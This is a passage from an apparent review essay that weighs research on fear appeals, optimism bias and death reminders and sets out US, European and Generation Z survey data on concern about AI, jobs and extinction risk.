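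An average can also hide individual messages that backfired. Among the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, one urged people with bulimia to seek help. The frightening message had an effect of −0.60 when it described seeking help as difficult and 1.40 when it described it as easy, but each figure comes from only 22 people. A larger study of smokers' intentions to quit, with more than 270 people in each comparison, found effects of −0.01 with low efficacy and 0.81 with high efficacy. The −0.01 is more consistent with a message that has no effect than with one that does harm. In a small study of exercise, the frightening message worked best with no efficacy statement, which is the opposite of what Witte would expect.

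Bigsby and Albarracín separated messages that did not mention efficacy from those that undermined it. Even fear appeals that cast doubt on whether the recommended action would work had a positive average effect (0.23, from 17 comparisons). Those that cast doubt on people's ability to carry it out had an effect indistinguishable from zero (0.09, from 10 comparisons). The researchers suspect that the frightening messages may have been better written than the comparison messages. Their review is also not fully independent of the earlier meta-analysis, because Albarracín worked on both and the later one started from the earlier list of studies, adding only 15 comparisons.

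There is good evidence that offering a workable action helps, but only thin evidence that fear without one does harm. Both reviews measured persuasion, so they provide little evidence about distress, which a message could cause without changing behaviour.

Newer studies give more reason to doubt that changed attitudes turn into action. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review, covers 54 articles, 42 published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people took a tetanus vaccine. An experiment during the pandemic, *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, found that a highly threatening article did not increase people's intentions to comply. But the test was weak, because the two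 groups' average scores for perceived threat were nearly the same (16.86 and 16.53). Most readers probably already knew how frightened they were of COVID-19, and one article could do little to change that.

### Optimism about one's own chances

People also respond to warnings by thinking the harm will happen to somebody else. Neil Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic Optimism about Future Life Events*, asked 258 students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. In a second study, students read lists of factors that other students had said would improve those other students' own chances. The readers became less optimistic but remained somewhat so.

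Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn (2011) argue, in *Unrealistic Optimism about Future Life Events: A Cautionary Note*, that most people can rate their own risk as below average without anyone being biased. Suppose 5 people in 100 will get a disease, so the average risk is 5%. If the other 95 have good reason to know they are safe, they correctly answer "below average", and the group as a whole looks too optimistic.

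Comparative optimism could matter a good deal for job loss. A bookkeeper may fully accept that AI will eliminate millions of jobs and still not save or retrain, because she expects to keep her own. Giving her a forecast for bookkeepers would probably help more than repeating the general one more loudly. Comparative optimism matters much less for extinction, because nobody can expect to be safer than everyone else.

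In *How Unrealistic Optimism Is Maintained in the Face of Reality* (2011), Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan asked participants to estimate their chances of suffering various misfortunes, showed them the average figure for people like them, and later asked them to estimate again. Participants moved further towards the average when it was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher. For example, someone who had guessed 40% and learned that the average was 30% might lower their estimate nearly to 30%, while someone who had guessed 10% would barely raise theirs.

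The objection to this work is also statistical. *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating* (2016), by Punit Shah and colleagues, showed that the method can make rational people look biased. The experimenters count it as bad news when the average risk is higher than a person's estimate of her own. But a non-smoker may already know that the average risk of lung cancer is higher than hers, so hearing the figure gives her no reason to change her answer. Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias remains when researchers correct for this. In 2022, however, Jason Burton and colleagues found the same lopsided updating for neutral events, where a higher or lower probability is neither good nor bad news. The original finding is therefore too contested to support the claim that the public cannot take in bad news about AI.

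### Hope that saps effort, and pessimism that helps

Gabriele Oettingen distinguishes expecting a good outcome from daydreaming about it. In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future* (2002), she and Doris Mayer followed graduates who were looking for work. Those who expected to find a job did better later, while those who often fantasised about it received fewer offers and earned less. The study could not rule out other differences between the graduates, so Heather Kappes and Oettingen ran the experiments in *Positive Fantasies About Idealized Futures Sap Energy* (2011). People asked to imagine an ideal future had less energy afterwards, measured partly by systolic blood pressure, than people who imagined it more critically. Kappes and Oettingen think that people who have already enjoyed success in their imagination feel less need to work for it.

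A later paper with Eesha Sharma is closer to public problems. People who had pictured the happy resolution of a crisis were less willing to give a charity a large amount of money or time, but no less willing to give a small amount. Governments and voters preparing for AI face large requests. A speech about cured diseases and universal wealth could therefore reduce support for costly safeguards, though experiments on donations are not enough to show that it would.

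Oettingen's remedy is to picture the good outcome and then the main obstacle to it. In her experiments, this raised effort when people thought success was likely and lowered it when they did not. The method resembles conditional optimism, which also involves naming the obstacle. Her results show that conditional optimism depends on efficacy, because people who think the obstacle is insurmountable have reason to stop trying.

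Some people prepare well by expecting the worst, a habit Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor (1986) described in *Defensive Pessimism*. Defensive pessimists set low expectations before a test, go through everything that could go wrong, and then do about as well as optimists with similar records. They did worse when the experimenters encouraged them by pointing out how well they had done before. Anxiety is part of how these people prepare, so reassurance disrupts their preparation.

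A parent or teacher who wants to reassure a student about AI could make the same mistake. But defensive pessimism works for a test because there is something to study. A student can imagine extinction in detail and still have nothing to study. She may only be worrying, and it would be misleading to cite Norem and Cantor as evidence that worry will do her good.

### Distance and death

Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's *construal level theory* holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. An event can seem distant because it is far away in time or place, would happen to other people, or is unlikely. Someone who is moving house thinks about starting a new life when the move is a year away, and about packing boxes the day before. A meta-analysis of 267 experiments by Soderberg and colleagues (2015) found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction, though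 most of those studies measured judgments rather than behaviour.

The theory implies that a warning about 2040 may win agreement without leading people to make plans. "Superintelligence could end human control" makes people think about principles, while "your firm may automate invoicing in spring" makes them think about what to learn by then. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises campaigners to talk about jobs and children, because people have no personal experience of an AI takeover. Researchers have also tried to make climate change feel closer, including in a 63-country experiment.

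In Witte's model, however, making a threat feel nearer also makes it feel larger, and a reader who still sees nothing to do about it is more likely to avoid it. Abstract thinking may also help with some kinds of preparation. For example, a voter asked whether companies should have to prove their systems are safe needs a principle more than a plan for next week.

Trippenbach and colleagues also warn campaigners against talking about extinction at all, partly because of *terror management theory*. According to this theory, people reminded that they will die protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their view of the world. In a 1989 study, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked some American judges to think about their own deaths before setting bail for a woman accused of prostitution. These judges set bail at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the other judges. Applied to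 AI, the theory suggests that people will dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to defend themselves.

Trippenbach and colleagues say their advice rests on "well-established principles of human psychology", which is too strong for this theory. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a classic experiment in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants. In the original, thinking about their own death strengthened Americans' preference for a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. The new study found no such effect, even in laboratories that followed the original researchers' advice. Defenders of the theory, led by Armand Chatard, replied that the team should have excluded laboratories with too few participants, and that without those laboratories an effect appeared in the ones that had followed the advice. Bjørn Sætrevik and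 Hallgeir Sjåstad also failed to find the effect in preregistered experiments, whose methods and analysis they had fixed in advance.

Fear appeals offer a more direct test, because 89 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review involved messages that mentioned death. The reviewers tested three predictions from terror management theory and found support for none. Mentioning death may still weaken a message, since in same-day measurements the messages that mentioned it had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for the others. The reviewers treated this as no difference because the confidence intervals overlap slightly, but such a small overlap is weak evidence that the effects are equal. The messages also differed in topic, so mentioning death may not have caused the gap. Campaigners may do better by talking about jobs than about extinction, but the theory is too uncertain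 to establish this without experiments on AI messages.

### When one person can do little

Sunscreen protects the person who wears it whatever everyone else does, but a letter, a vote or a protest can help prevent a loss of control over AI only if many others act too and the resulting policy works. This makes response efficacy, which mattered most in Bigsby and Albarracín's study, the hardest kind of efficacy to offer honestly. Health messages also say little about whether people believe that a group can succeed together, which the psychologist Albert Bandura called *collective efficacy*. Someone may feel powerless alone and still think that her union or her country could do something.

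About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín examined concerned health. Messages about the environment and society, which are closer to AI, had an average effect of only d = 0.06, which would move the typical reader to about the 52nd percentile. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for a similar category, with an interval from almost zero to 0.45. With 11 comparisons in one review and 13 samples in the other, it is unclear whether fear works nearly as well for shared problems as for personal ones or hardly at all.

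The model's categories also fit shared risks poorly. Witte counts angry protests by people who live near a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear instead of danger. But if they protest until the authorities close the reactor, they have removed a danger that none of them could have removed alone. A researcher who applied her categories to AI might group a demonstrator outside a laboratory with someone who refuses to read the news. Refusing to read is also hard to classify. It would count as a failure in a study of cancer screening, but for someone who has already done what little she can about AI, reading less may be a sensible way to protect her sleep.

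Disbelief is also harder to interpret when the warning is about AI. When a smoker says that cigarettes are harmless, a researcher can reasonably suspect defensiveness, because the medical evidence is overwhelming. Experts still disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, so a researcher who recorded a reader's disbelief as denial would be assuming that the warning was right.

Researchers measured the outcome on the day people saw the message in 194 of the 244 samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues report timing. Warnings about AI reach people repeatedly over years, and their effects may fade or build up in ways a single session cannot show. The participants were 23 on average, and more than half of the samples consisted of university students, so the results describe young adults better than the older people who hold most political offices.

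## What adults feel about advanced AI: the surveys

The experiments on fear appeals mostly tested students in a single sitting. Surveys can cover a whole population, and repeating the same question for years can show whether feelings change. Few pollsters have done this for AI, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys give only a snapshot, which makes real shifts in opinion hard to track. The longest-running AI surveys cover the United States.

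### Concern rose in 2023 and then levelled off

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. It published the full series after its latest survey, of 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Fieldwork | More concerned than excited | Both equally | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
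| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise happened in under eight months, between December 2022 and August 2023. Since then the total has moved by no more than two points, too little to distinguish from chance, although concern among adults under 30 kept rising. Pew used a longer description of AI in 2021 and added some telephone interviews after June 2024, but neither change can explain the jump, because the surveys just before and after it used the same wording and took place entirely online.

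ChatGPT came out two weeks before the December 2022 survey. Over the following months, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time and prominent researchers warned of extinction, so Pew's figures can't show which of these made people more concerned. Concern also rose in Britain. After six years of tracking the question, YouGov (2023) found a sudden 10-point rise in the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival.

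Americans don't react to every new technology this way. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the interviewer Wiblin that in a 1999 poll 62% liked having access to all the information on the internet, and that few worried about its effect on society. She called the comparison "apples and oranges", partly because people chose to go online but often can't tell when they are dealing with AI.

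Expectations about jobs have continued to worsen. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026), which asked a different question, found a rise from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. But workers are hardly more worried about their own jobs. In July 2023, 35% told YouGov they were concerned that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI, and YouGov (2026) found 36% between 31 March and 2 April 2026.

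That gap looks like the comparative optimism that Weinstein found in his students, but the workers may also be right. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer junior staff, people who already have jobs are safer than people looking for one. YouGov asked only employed people, so the survey left out unemployed graduates who were looking for work.

### Concern about extinction, and who feels it

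YouGov has also repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023), as were 43% of 1,989 that November. The share fell to 36% of 1,110 adults surveyed between 27 November and 3 December 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and was back up to 45% of 1,099 in the spring 2026 survey. The 2024 dip is probably too large to be chance, but comparing only the first and last surveys would miss it.

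The average may also hide groups moving in opposite directions. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The 19-point rise among liberals should have pulled up the national figure, yet the spring 2026 total was no higher than in April 2023. Either moderates became less concerned, or much of the liberal rise came after the spring.

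Pew's broader question showed no such split a year earlier. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Republicans had been the more concerned party in previous years. Liberals may have turned against AI partly because a president they oppose champions it, but the surveys' dates and questions differ too much to establish that. The partisan gap also depends heavily on the question, as two polls that YouGov conducted within a week of each other in September 2026 show. In *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that views did not closely follow party or age.

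Other personal characteristics don't predict concern well either. In an American study from October 2025, the research group Clearer Thinking found that demographics explained only 8% of the variation in how concerned people were. Women and spiritual people were slightly more concerned, and political alignment made no significant difference.

Surveys give conflicting evidence on whether people who use AI more fear it less. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. The Chapman University Survey of American Fears found the reverse in 2026 with a different question. In that survey, 46% of weekly users feared that AI would harm politics, compared with 55% of non-users. The two groups of users are hardly comparable, because frequent users in early 2023 were mostly enthusiasts who read a good deal about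 AI, including its dangers, while by 2026 many ordinary office workers used it every week.

### AI in the top ten fears

The Chapman survey made headlines in October 2026 because two fears about AI had entered its top ten. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, had surveyed 1,221 adults online between 7 and 21 April, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. KPQ's *AI Just Cracked America's Top 10 Fears (My Local Ones Differ)* (2026) reports that 61.1% were afraid or very afraid of corrupt government officials, the most common fear. A world war came second at 58%, AI harming the political process third at 51.9%, and AI hurting the economy seventh at 49.7%.

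The exact ranks mean little. Popular Science gives the margin of error as ±3.79 points, and third to tenth place range only from 51.9% to 47.3%. Third place is 0.1 points, or about one respondent, ahead of fourth, the fear that a loved one will become seriously ill. If NORC had drawn another sample in the same two weeks, AI's harm to politics could easily have come sixth. The survey is better evidence that a world war frightens more Americans than AI does.

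A fear's rank also depends on how other fears have changed. Chapman University's *Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025) Compared* (2025) shows that 49.2% of respondents in 2025 were afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, although several outlets reported that Chapman first asked about AI in 2026. That figure would have ranked eighth in 2026, but it missed the top ten in 2025 because other fears were more common then. Chapman University's *What Americans Fear Most in 2025* (2025) put fear of corrupt officials at 69% and of economic collapse at 58.2%, and both had fallen by more than seven points by 2026. Some of that fall may come from a change of contractor, since a different company, SSRS, collected the 2025 data (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, *Survey of American Fears Methods Report*, 2025).

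Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* mentions five separate fears about AI, concerning politics, the economy, the environment, work and personal relationships. None concerns extinction. Listing five fears separately also gave AI more chances to reach the top ten than a single entry would have.

### Why polls disagree about extinction

Estimates of how many Americans worry about extinction from AI vary widely. In the spring of 2026, YouGov found that 45% were concerned. A few weeks later, between 29 May and 3 June, 27% of 3,008 registered voters said that extinction from AI was likely, as Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents in September 2026 were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The September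 poll followed a burst of warnings, but the questions also differ. A person can be concerned about something she thinks unlikely, and agreeing that AI "could threaten" survival is a much weaker claim than agreeing that it "will cause the end".

In January 2023, months before the extinction statement, 55% of respondents had already told Monmouth University by telephone that they were worried about an existential threat from AI, according to a list kept by AI Impacts. Comparing that figure with YouGov's 45% would suggest a decline in worry that neither pollster measured.

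Answers about likelihood are also less precise than they seem. When YouGov asked in 2023 which of nine things might wipe out humanity, 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to do it. But 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. Few of these people can have meant a probability they would bet on, and "somewhat likely" may often have meant only that they could imagine it happening.

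Answers about jobs vary much less. Four American polls in the first half of 2026 found that between 64% and 72% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reported the highest figure, after asking 1,690 adults on 18–19 June whether they agreed with a statement to that effect. People tend to agree with statements whatever they contain, but Pew got 71% in the same month when it offered several answers to choose from. People have probably thought more about jobs than about extinction, so the wording of the question affects their answers less.

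Survey answers also depend on whether the pollster mentions the danger first. When Pew asked Americans to describe the main risks of AI in their own words, the most common worries were about people losing human abilities. One teacher feared that children would no longer develop their own curiosity and creativity. A notable share mentioned the films *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Yam said, but catastrophe was not the leading theme. A question that names extinction measures how people react to the idea, which many of them may not have thought about recently.

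YouGov's spring 2026 survey allows a rare comparison of opinion with emotion because it also let people choose any number of feelings about AI. Of the respondents, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned", but only 23% chose "scared" and 14% "overwhelmed". About twice as many people were concerned that AI would end the human race as said they were scared of AI. While 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, only 19% expected it to affect their own life that much.

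### Concerned, but about other things first

*Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important. People can worry about an issue without ranking it high, and many do with AI. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters, or more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, left AI out of their top two.

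Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". A father who can't pay his rent and can list only two issues will name the cost of living and still be frightened for his children. Others may think the danger is several decades away, or that politicians can't prevent it. But some respondents surely didn't take their own answer about extinction seriously.

The pattern extends to Europe. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that, without prompting, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average. Trippenbach and colleagues think people see AI as one of several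 pressures that make life less secure. If so, the ranking may understate concern about AI, because a translator who has lost half her clients to a chatbot may answer "unemployment".

Low salience doesn't come from a feeling that the subject is overblown. Yam reported that 21% of Americans thought people were making AI a bigger deal than it is, while 36% thought they were making it a smaller deal than it is. People also favour action when a pollster suggests it. Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, 65% of 1,330 adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Legislators can ignore that majority at little risk if almost none of its members vote on the issue.

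### Nervousness and expectations in other countries

Americans are among the more worried populations. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked. In 2024 and 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked people in about 30 countries whether AI products made them nervous and, separately, whether they made them excited. In both years, about half said yes to each question. Nervousness tended to be highest in English-speaking countries and was low in Japan.

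Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, using Ipsos's 2024 data, reported that 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. This gap is too wide to be sampling error, but it may exaggerate the difference between whole populations, because Ipsos recruits online and in several middle-income countries its respondents are richer, better educated and more urban than the average citizen.

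*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a Swedish survey of what people expect to happen and when. Of a random sample of 4,046 adults invited between 24 June and 21 October 2024, 1,026 took part. Most of them (82.6%) thought medical breakthroughs were certain. Far fewer expected mass unemployment (40.9%), serious damage to democracy (38.7%) or superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%). Only 28.4% thought AI would ever do all types of jobs as well as humans.

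More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI to match human workers. A respondent could consistently believe that AI will become smarter than people but never do some manual work, such as repairing boilers, because the question about work covered every type of job. But the results also suggest that many people answered each question separately, without a single picture of the future in mind.

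Respondents expected major medical advances within 6 to 10 years, but thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away. If construal level theory is right, such a distant event will seem abstract and give people little reason to prepare. The long wait they expect may also help explain why a third of a population can believe machines will escape control and not visibly panic.

Fors Connolly and colleagues then sorted people by their pattern of answers. The largest group (46.7%) were optimists, who expected medical advances and few harms. In a second group (42.2%), about 81% expected medical advances and 65% also expected uncontrollable superintelligence. A poll that made this group choose between optimism and pessimism would misdescribe them, because they expected both great benefits and grave danger. The remaining 11.2% expected little benefit or danger. People with higher education were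 more likely to be optimists. The group sizes are approximate because three-quarters of those invited did not answer, and the fieldwork predates the louder warnings of 2026.

### Measuring AI anxiety

Psychologists measure anxiety about AI with longer questionnaires. The best known comes from Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang (2022), in *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale*. It has 21 statements, which respondents rate by how far they agree, in four groups:

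- **Learning:** anxiety about having to understand and use AI products.
- **Job replacement:** fear that AI will take over people's work or make them dependent and lazy.
- **Sociotechnical blindness:** fear that people will misuse AI, or that it will malfunction or get out of control.
- **AI configuration:** unease about humanlike machines.

A total score on this scale is a poor measure of fear of extinction. A student who dreads a course on machine learning and finds humanoid robots creepy will score high even if she has never heard that AI might kill everyone. A programmer who expects that outcome, but enjoys learning new tools and feels safe in his job, could score quite low. The items on loss of control come closest to measuring this fear, but someone who agrees with them may be thinking of a faulty self-driving car.

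Other questionnaires come closer to the subject. The short scale of attitudes towards AI by Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues (2021) includes the statement that AI will destroy humankind, but combines it with items on job losses and general fear, so the score can't separate these worries. Alkhalifah and colleagues (2024) drew on the theologian Paul Tillich to ask people in Saudi Arabia about death, emptiness and meaninglessness in relation to AI. These questions are closer to dread, but someone may feel that AI makes life meaningless without expecting it to kill anyone.

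### How strong a feeling is, and how long it lasts

Like Pew's question, YouGov's scale from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned" doesn't measure whether anyone has lost sleep over AI. Most repeated polls can't show how long a feeling lasts either, because pollsters question new people each time or report only the totals. Pew's steady figure of about 52% might mean that the same half of the country has been uneasy since 2023, or that people become worried after a frightening headline, recover within a month, and are replaced by others. To tell which is true, a pollster has to question the same people again and compare each person's answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated its main questions about AI with 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, a few months after its spring survey, but its tables give only the totals for each survey and for groups such as parties and age bands.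 Even two interviews with the same person would show only whether her answer had changed, not how she felt in between.

Pollsters also rarely ask people what they did about their concern. Even if a survey found that worried people save more, the reason would be uncertain. A translator might save because she fears AI, or losing clients might have led her both to save and to fear AI.

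## What young people feel about advanced AI: the surveys

The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since 2023 because opposite changes in different age groups cancelled out. The Pew Research Center published results by age after its survey of 22–28 June 2026. The table gives the percentage in each group who were more concerned than excited.

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
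|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| August 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In August 2024, adults under 30 were 20 points less likely to be concerned than people aged 65 and over. By June 2026 the gap was four points, and for the first time a majority of under-30s were more concerned than excited. The share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned had fallen from 25% in 2021 to 11%. A rise of 16 points in two years is almost certainly not chance, though a change of a few points in one year may be, because each age group is only part of the sample.

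Gallup and Bentley University found the same late rise with a different question. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. The share in this age group who don't trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in one year.

Young adults have caught up with most of their elders on Pew's question about concern, and on some other questions they are the most negative age group. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from 17–23 February 2026. Among under-30s, 48% expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, compared with 35–39% in the older groups, and 37% expected it to affect them personally for the worse, compared with 28–30% of older people. Some of the gap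 with the oldest group on society's prospects is due to uncertainty, as 21% of people aged 65 and over weren't sure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of under-30s.

ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October 2026, a few weeks after the September warnings. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, as did 59% of people in their thirties and 53% of those aged 40 and over. The rise from Pew's 48% to 65% should not be attributed to the warnings, because Pew let people answer that the good and the bad would balance out, while nearly everyone in the October poll chose one side.

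### Less excited and angrier

The most detailed evidence about emotions comes from surveys of Generation Z (Americans born between 1997 and 2012), which Gallup conducts with the Walton Family Foundation, a funder of education projects, and the investment firm GSV Ventures. *Gen Z Is Using AI* (2025) reports a survey of 3,465 people aged 13 to 28, conducted on 6–13 March 2025. *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports a survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, conducted between 24 February and 4 March 2026. The figures below show how many agreed that AI made them feel each emotion.

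| AI makes me feel | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Non-users, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | no comparable figure | 49% | 69% | 28% |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | 18% | 59% |
| Excited | 36% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | 38% | 2% |

Between 2025 and 2026, young Americans became less hopeful and angrier, but no more anxious. The changes in excitement, hope and anger are well outside the margins of error, which were 2.4 points in 2025 and 3.6 in 2026.

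The respondents of 2026 were also a year older on average, but ageing could hardly have produced changes of 9 or 14 points. In 2025 the adults in the sample were more anxious than the school pupils (53% against 21%), but only about a sixteenth of the generation leaves school in a year. If that sixteenth went from the pupils' level of anxiety to the adults', the average would rise by two points.

Survey respondents who agree that AI "makes me angry" may be angry at different people. A student might blame AI companies, an employer who has stopped hiring juniors, a teacher who insists on a chatbot, or her classmates. The Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026) found that 41% of school pupils believed most or all of their classmates used AI for schoolwork when they weren't supposed to. Some of the anger is political, since 80% of under-30s in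 the October poll opposed a new data centre in their community, compared with 69% of people aged 65 and over.

Gallup found that among daily AI users, excitement fell by 18 points and hope by 11, but anger and anxiety stayed about the same. Most of the new anger must have come from people who use AI less often or not at all. These figures support a narrower claim than Gallup's conclusion that negative sentiment was rising even among frequent users.

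### Teenagers are calmer than people in their twenties

The 2025 gap between pupils (21%) and adults (53%) is one of the largest in any of these surveys. Gallup's 2026 report doesn't break down emotions by these two groups, but its researcher Zach Hrynowski said the oldest members of the generation were the angriest, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026).

Pew found a similar difference. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Of these, 36% expected AI to affect them positively over the next 20 years and 15% expected a negative effect. Among adults under 30, whom Pew surveyed about four months later, 20% expected a positive effect and 37% a negative one. Pew recruited the teenagers through their parents and the adults directly, so the samples aren't perfectly comparable,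 but recruitment alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

Teenagers were gloomier about AI's effect on society than about its effect on them. 31% expected AI to be good for society and 26% expected it to be bad. This may be comparative optimism again, although a 15-year-old who expects to learn the new tools before starting work may have good reason to be more hopeful about their own future.

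Schools may help keep pupils calm about AI. In *Frustration, Skepticism* (Walsh, 2026), Hrynowski says that young people are less anxious and angry, and more hopeful, when a trusted adult such as a teacher shows them a good way to learn with AI. In the 2025 survey, 57% of pupils at schools that allowed AI felt prepared to use it after graduating, compared with 32% at schools that didn't. These comparisons can't show that the guidance caused the confidence, because teachers who like AI may attract pupils who already like it.

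The generation's youngest members also came to feel better prepared for AI, despite anger and falling hope in the generation as a whole. Between the two surveys, the share of pupils who said their school had rules on AI rose from 51% to 74%, and the share who expected to know how to use AI in daily life when they left school rose from 44% to 56%. But the second question was only about daily life. Knowing how to write a good prompt is useful, though it won't help a pupil much if the firm she hoped to join stops hiring beginners.

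### Learning, creativity, first jobs and survival

Worries about learning are the most common by Gallup's headline figure. In 2026, eight in ten respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that AI designed to complete tasks faster would make learning harder. But the question mentioned only the harm, which probably raised the figure. When Gallup asked whether AI would help or hurt, 42% expected it to hurt their critical thinking and 38% their creativity.

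People report less harm from their own use of AI than they predict in general. In Pew's February survey, 20% of under-30s said that using chatbots hurt their creativity and 25% said it helped. People aged 30 to 49 were more positive, with 14% saying it hurt and 27% saying it helped.

Expectations about jobs have changed faster. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, about the same as among people aged 30 to 64. Gallup and Bentley found a rise from 62% to 75% in one year, and the share of young adults who expected more jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

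Polls differ on whether young people are more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on jobs. Quinnipiac University found Generation Z the most pessimistic generation in March 2026. CBS News (2026) and YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults on 13–15 May and found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to expect a reduction in jobs. Either way, most young adults expect a reduction.

Fear for one's own job is less common. In 2023, Gallup found that 22% of American workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete. Of the six job-related fears it tracks, this was the only one that had risen measurably since 2021. About 3 in 10 workers aged 18 to 34 shared it, according to Essence. Three years later, 69% of employed people of all ages told Quinnipiac that they weren't especially worried about losing their own job to AI, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans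 Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. But young workers' view of AI at work has worsened. In the Gallup and Walton surveys, the share of employed young people who thought its risks in the workforce outweighed its benefits rose from 37% to 48% in a year.

There is much less evidence about how young people see the risk of human extinction from AI. Gallup's 2026 report on Generation Z contains no question about extinction. In the October 2026 poll, 33% of all adults saw a high risk of it, but ABC's account breaks that figure down by party but not by age.

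Pew's survey of teenagers gives some idea of how readily the subject comes to mind. When the 26% who expected AI to be bad for society explained why in their own words, about a third mentioned overreliance or the loss of critical thinking and creativity, a quarter mentioned jobs, and about one in ten called AI a threat or ripe for misuse. One girl wrote that "the wrong person could make AI turn against humans". The three groups make up roughly 9%, 7% and 3% of all teenagers, and some of the 3% were thinking of criminals rather than extinction. The survey took place almost a year before the warnings of September 2026.

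### Changing what to study

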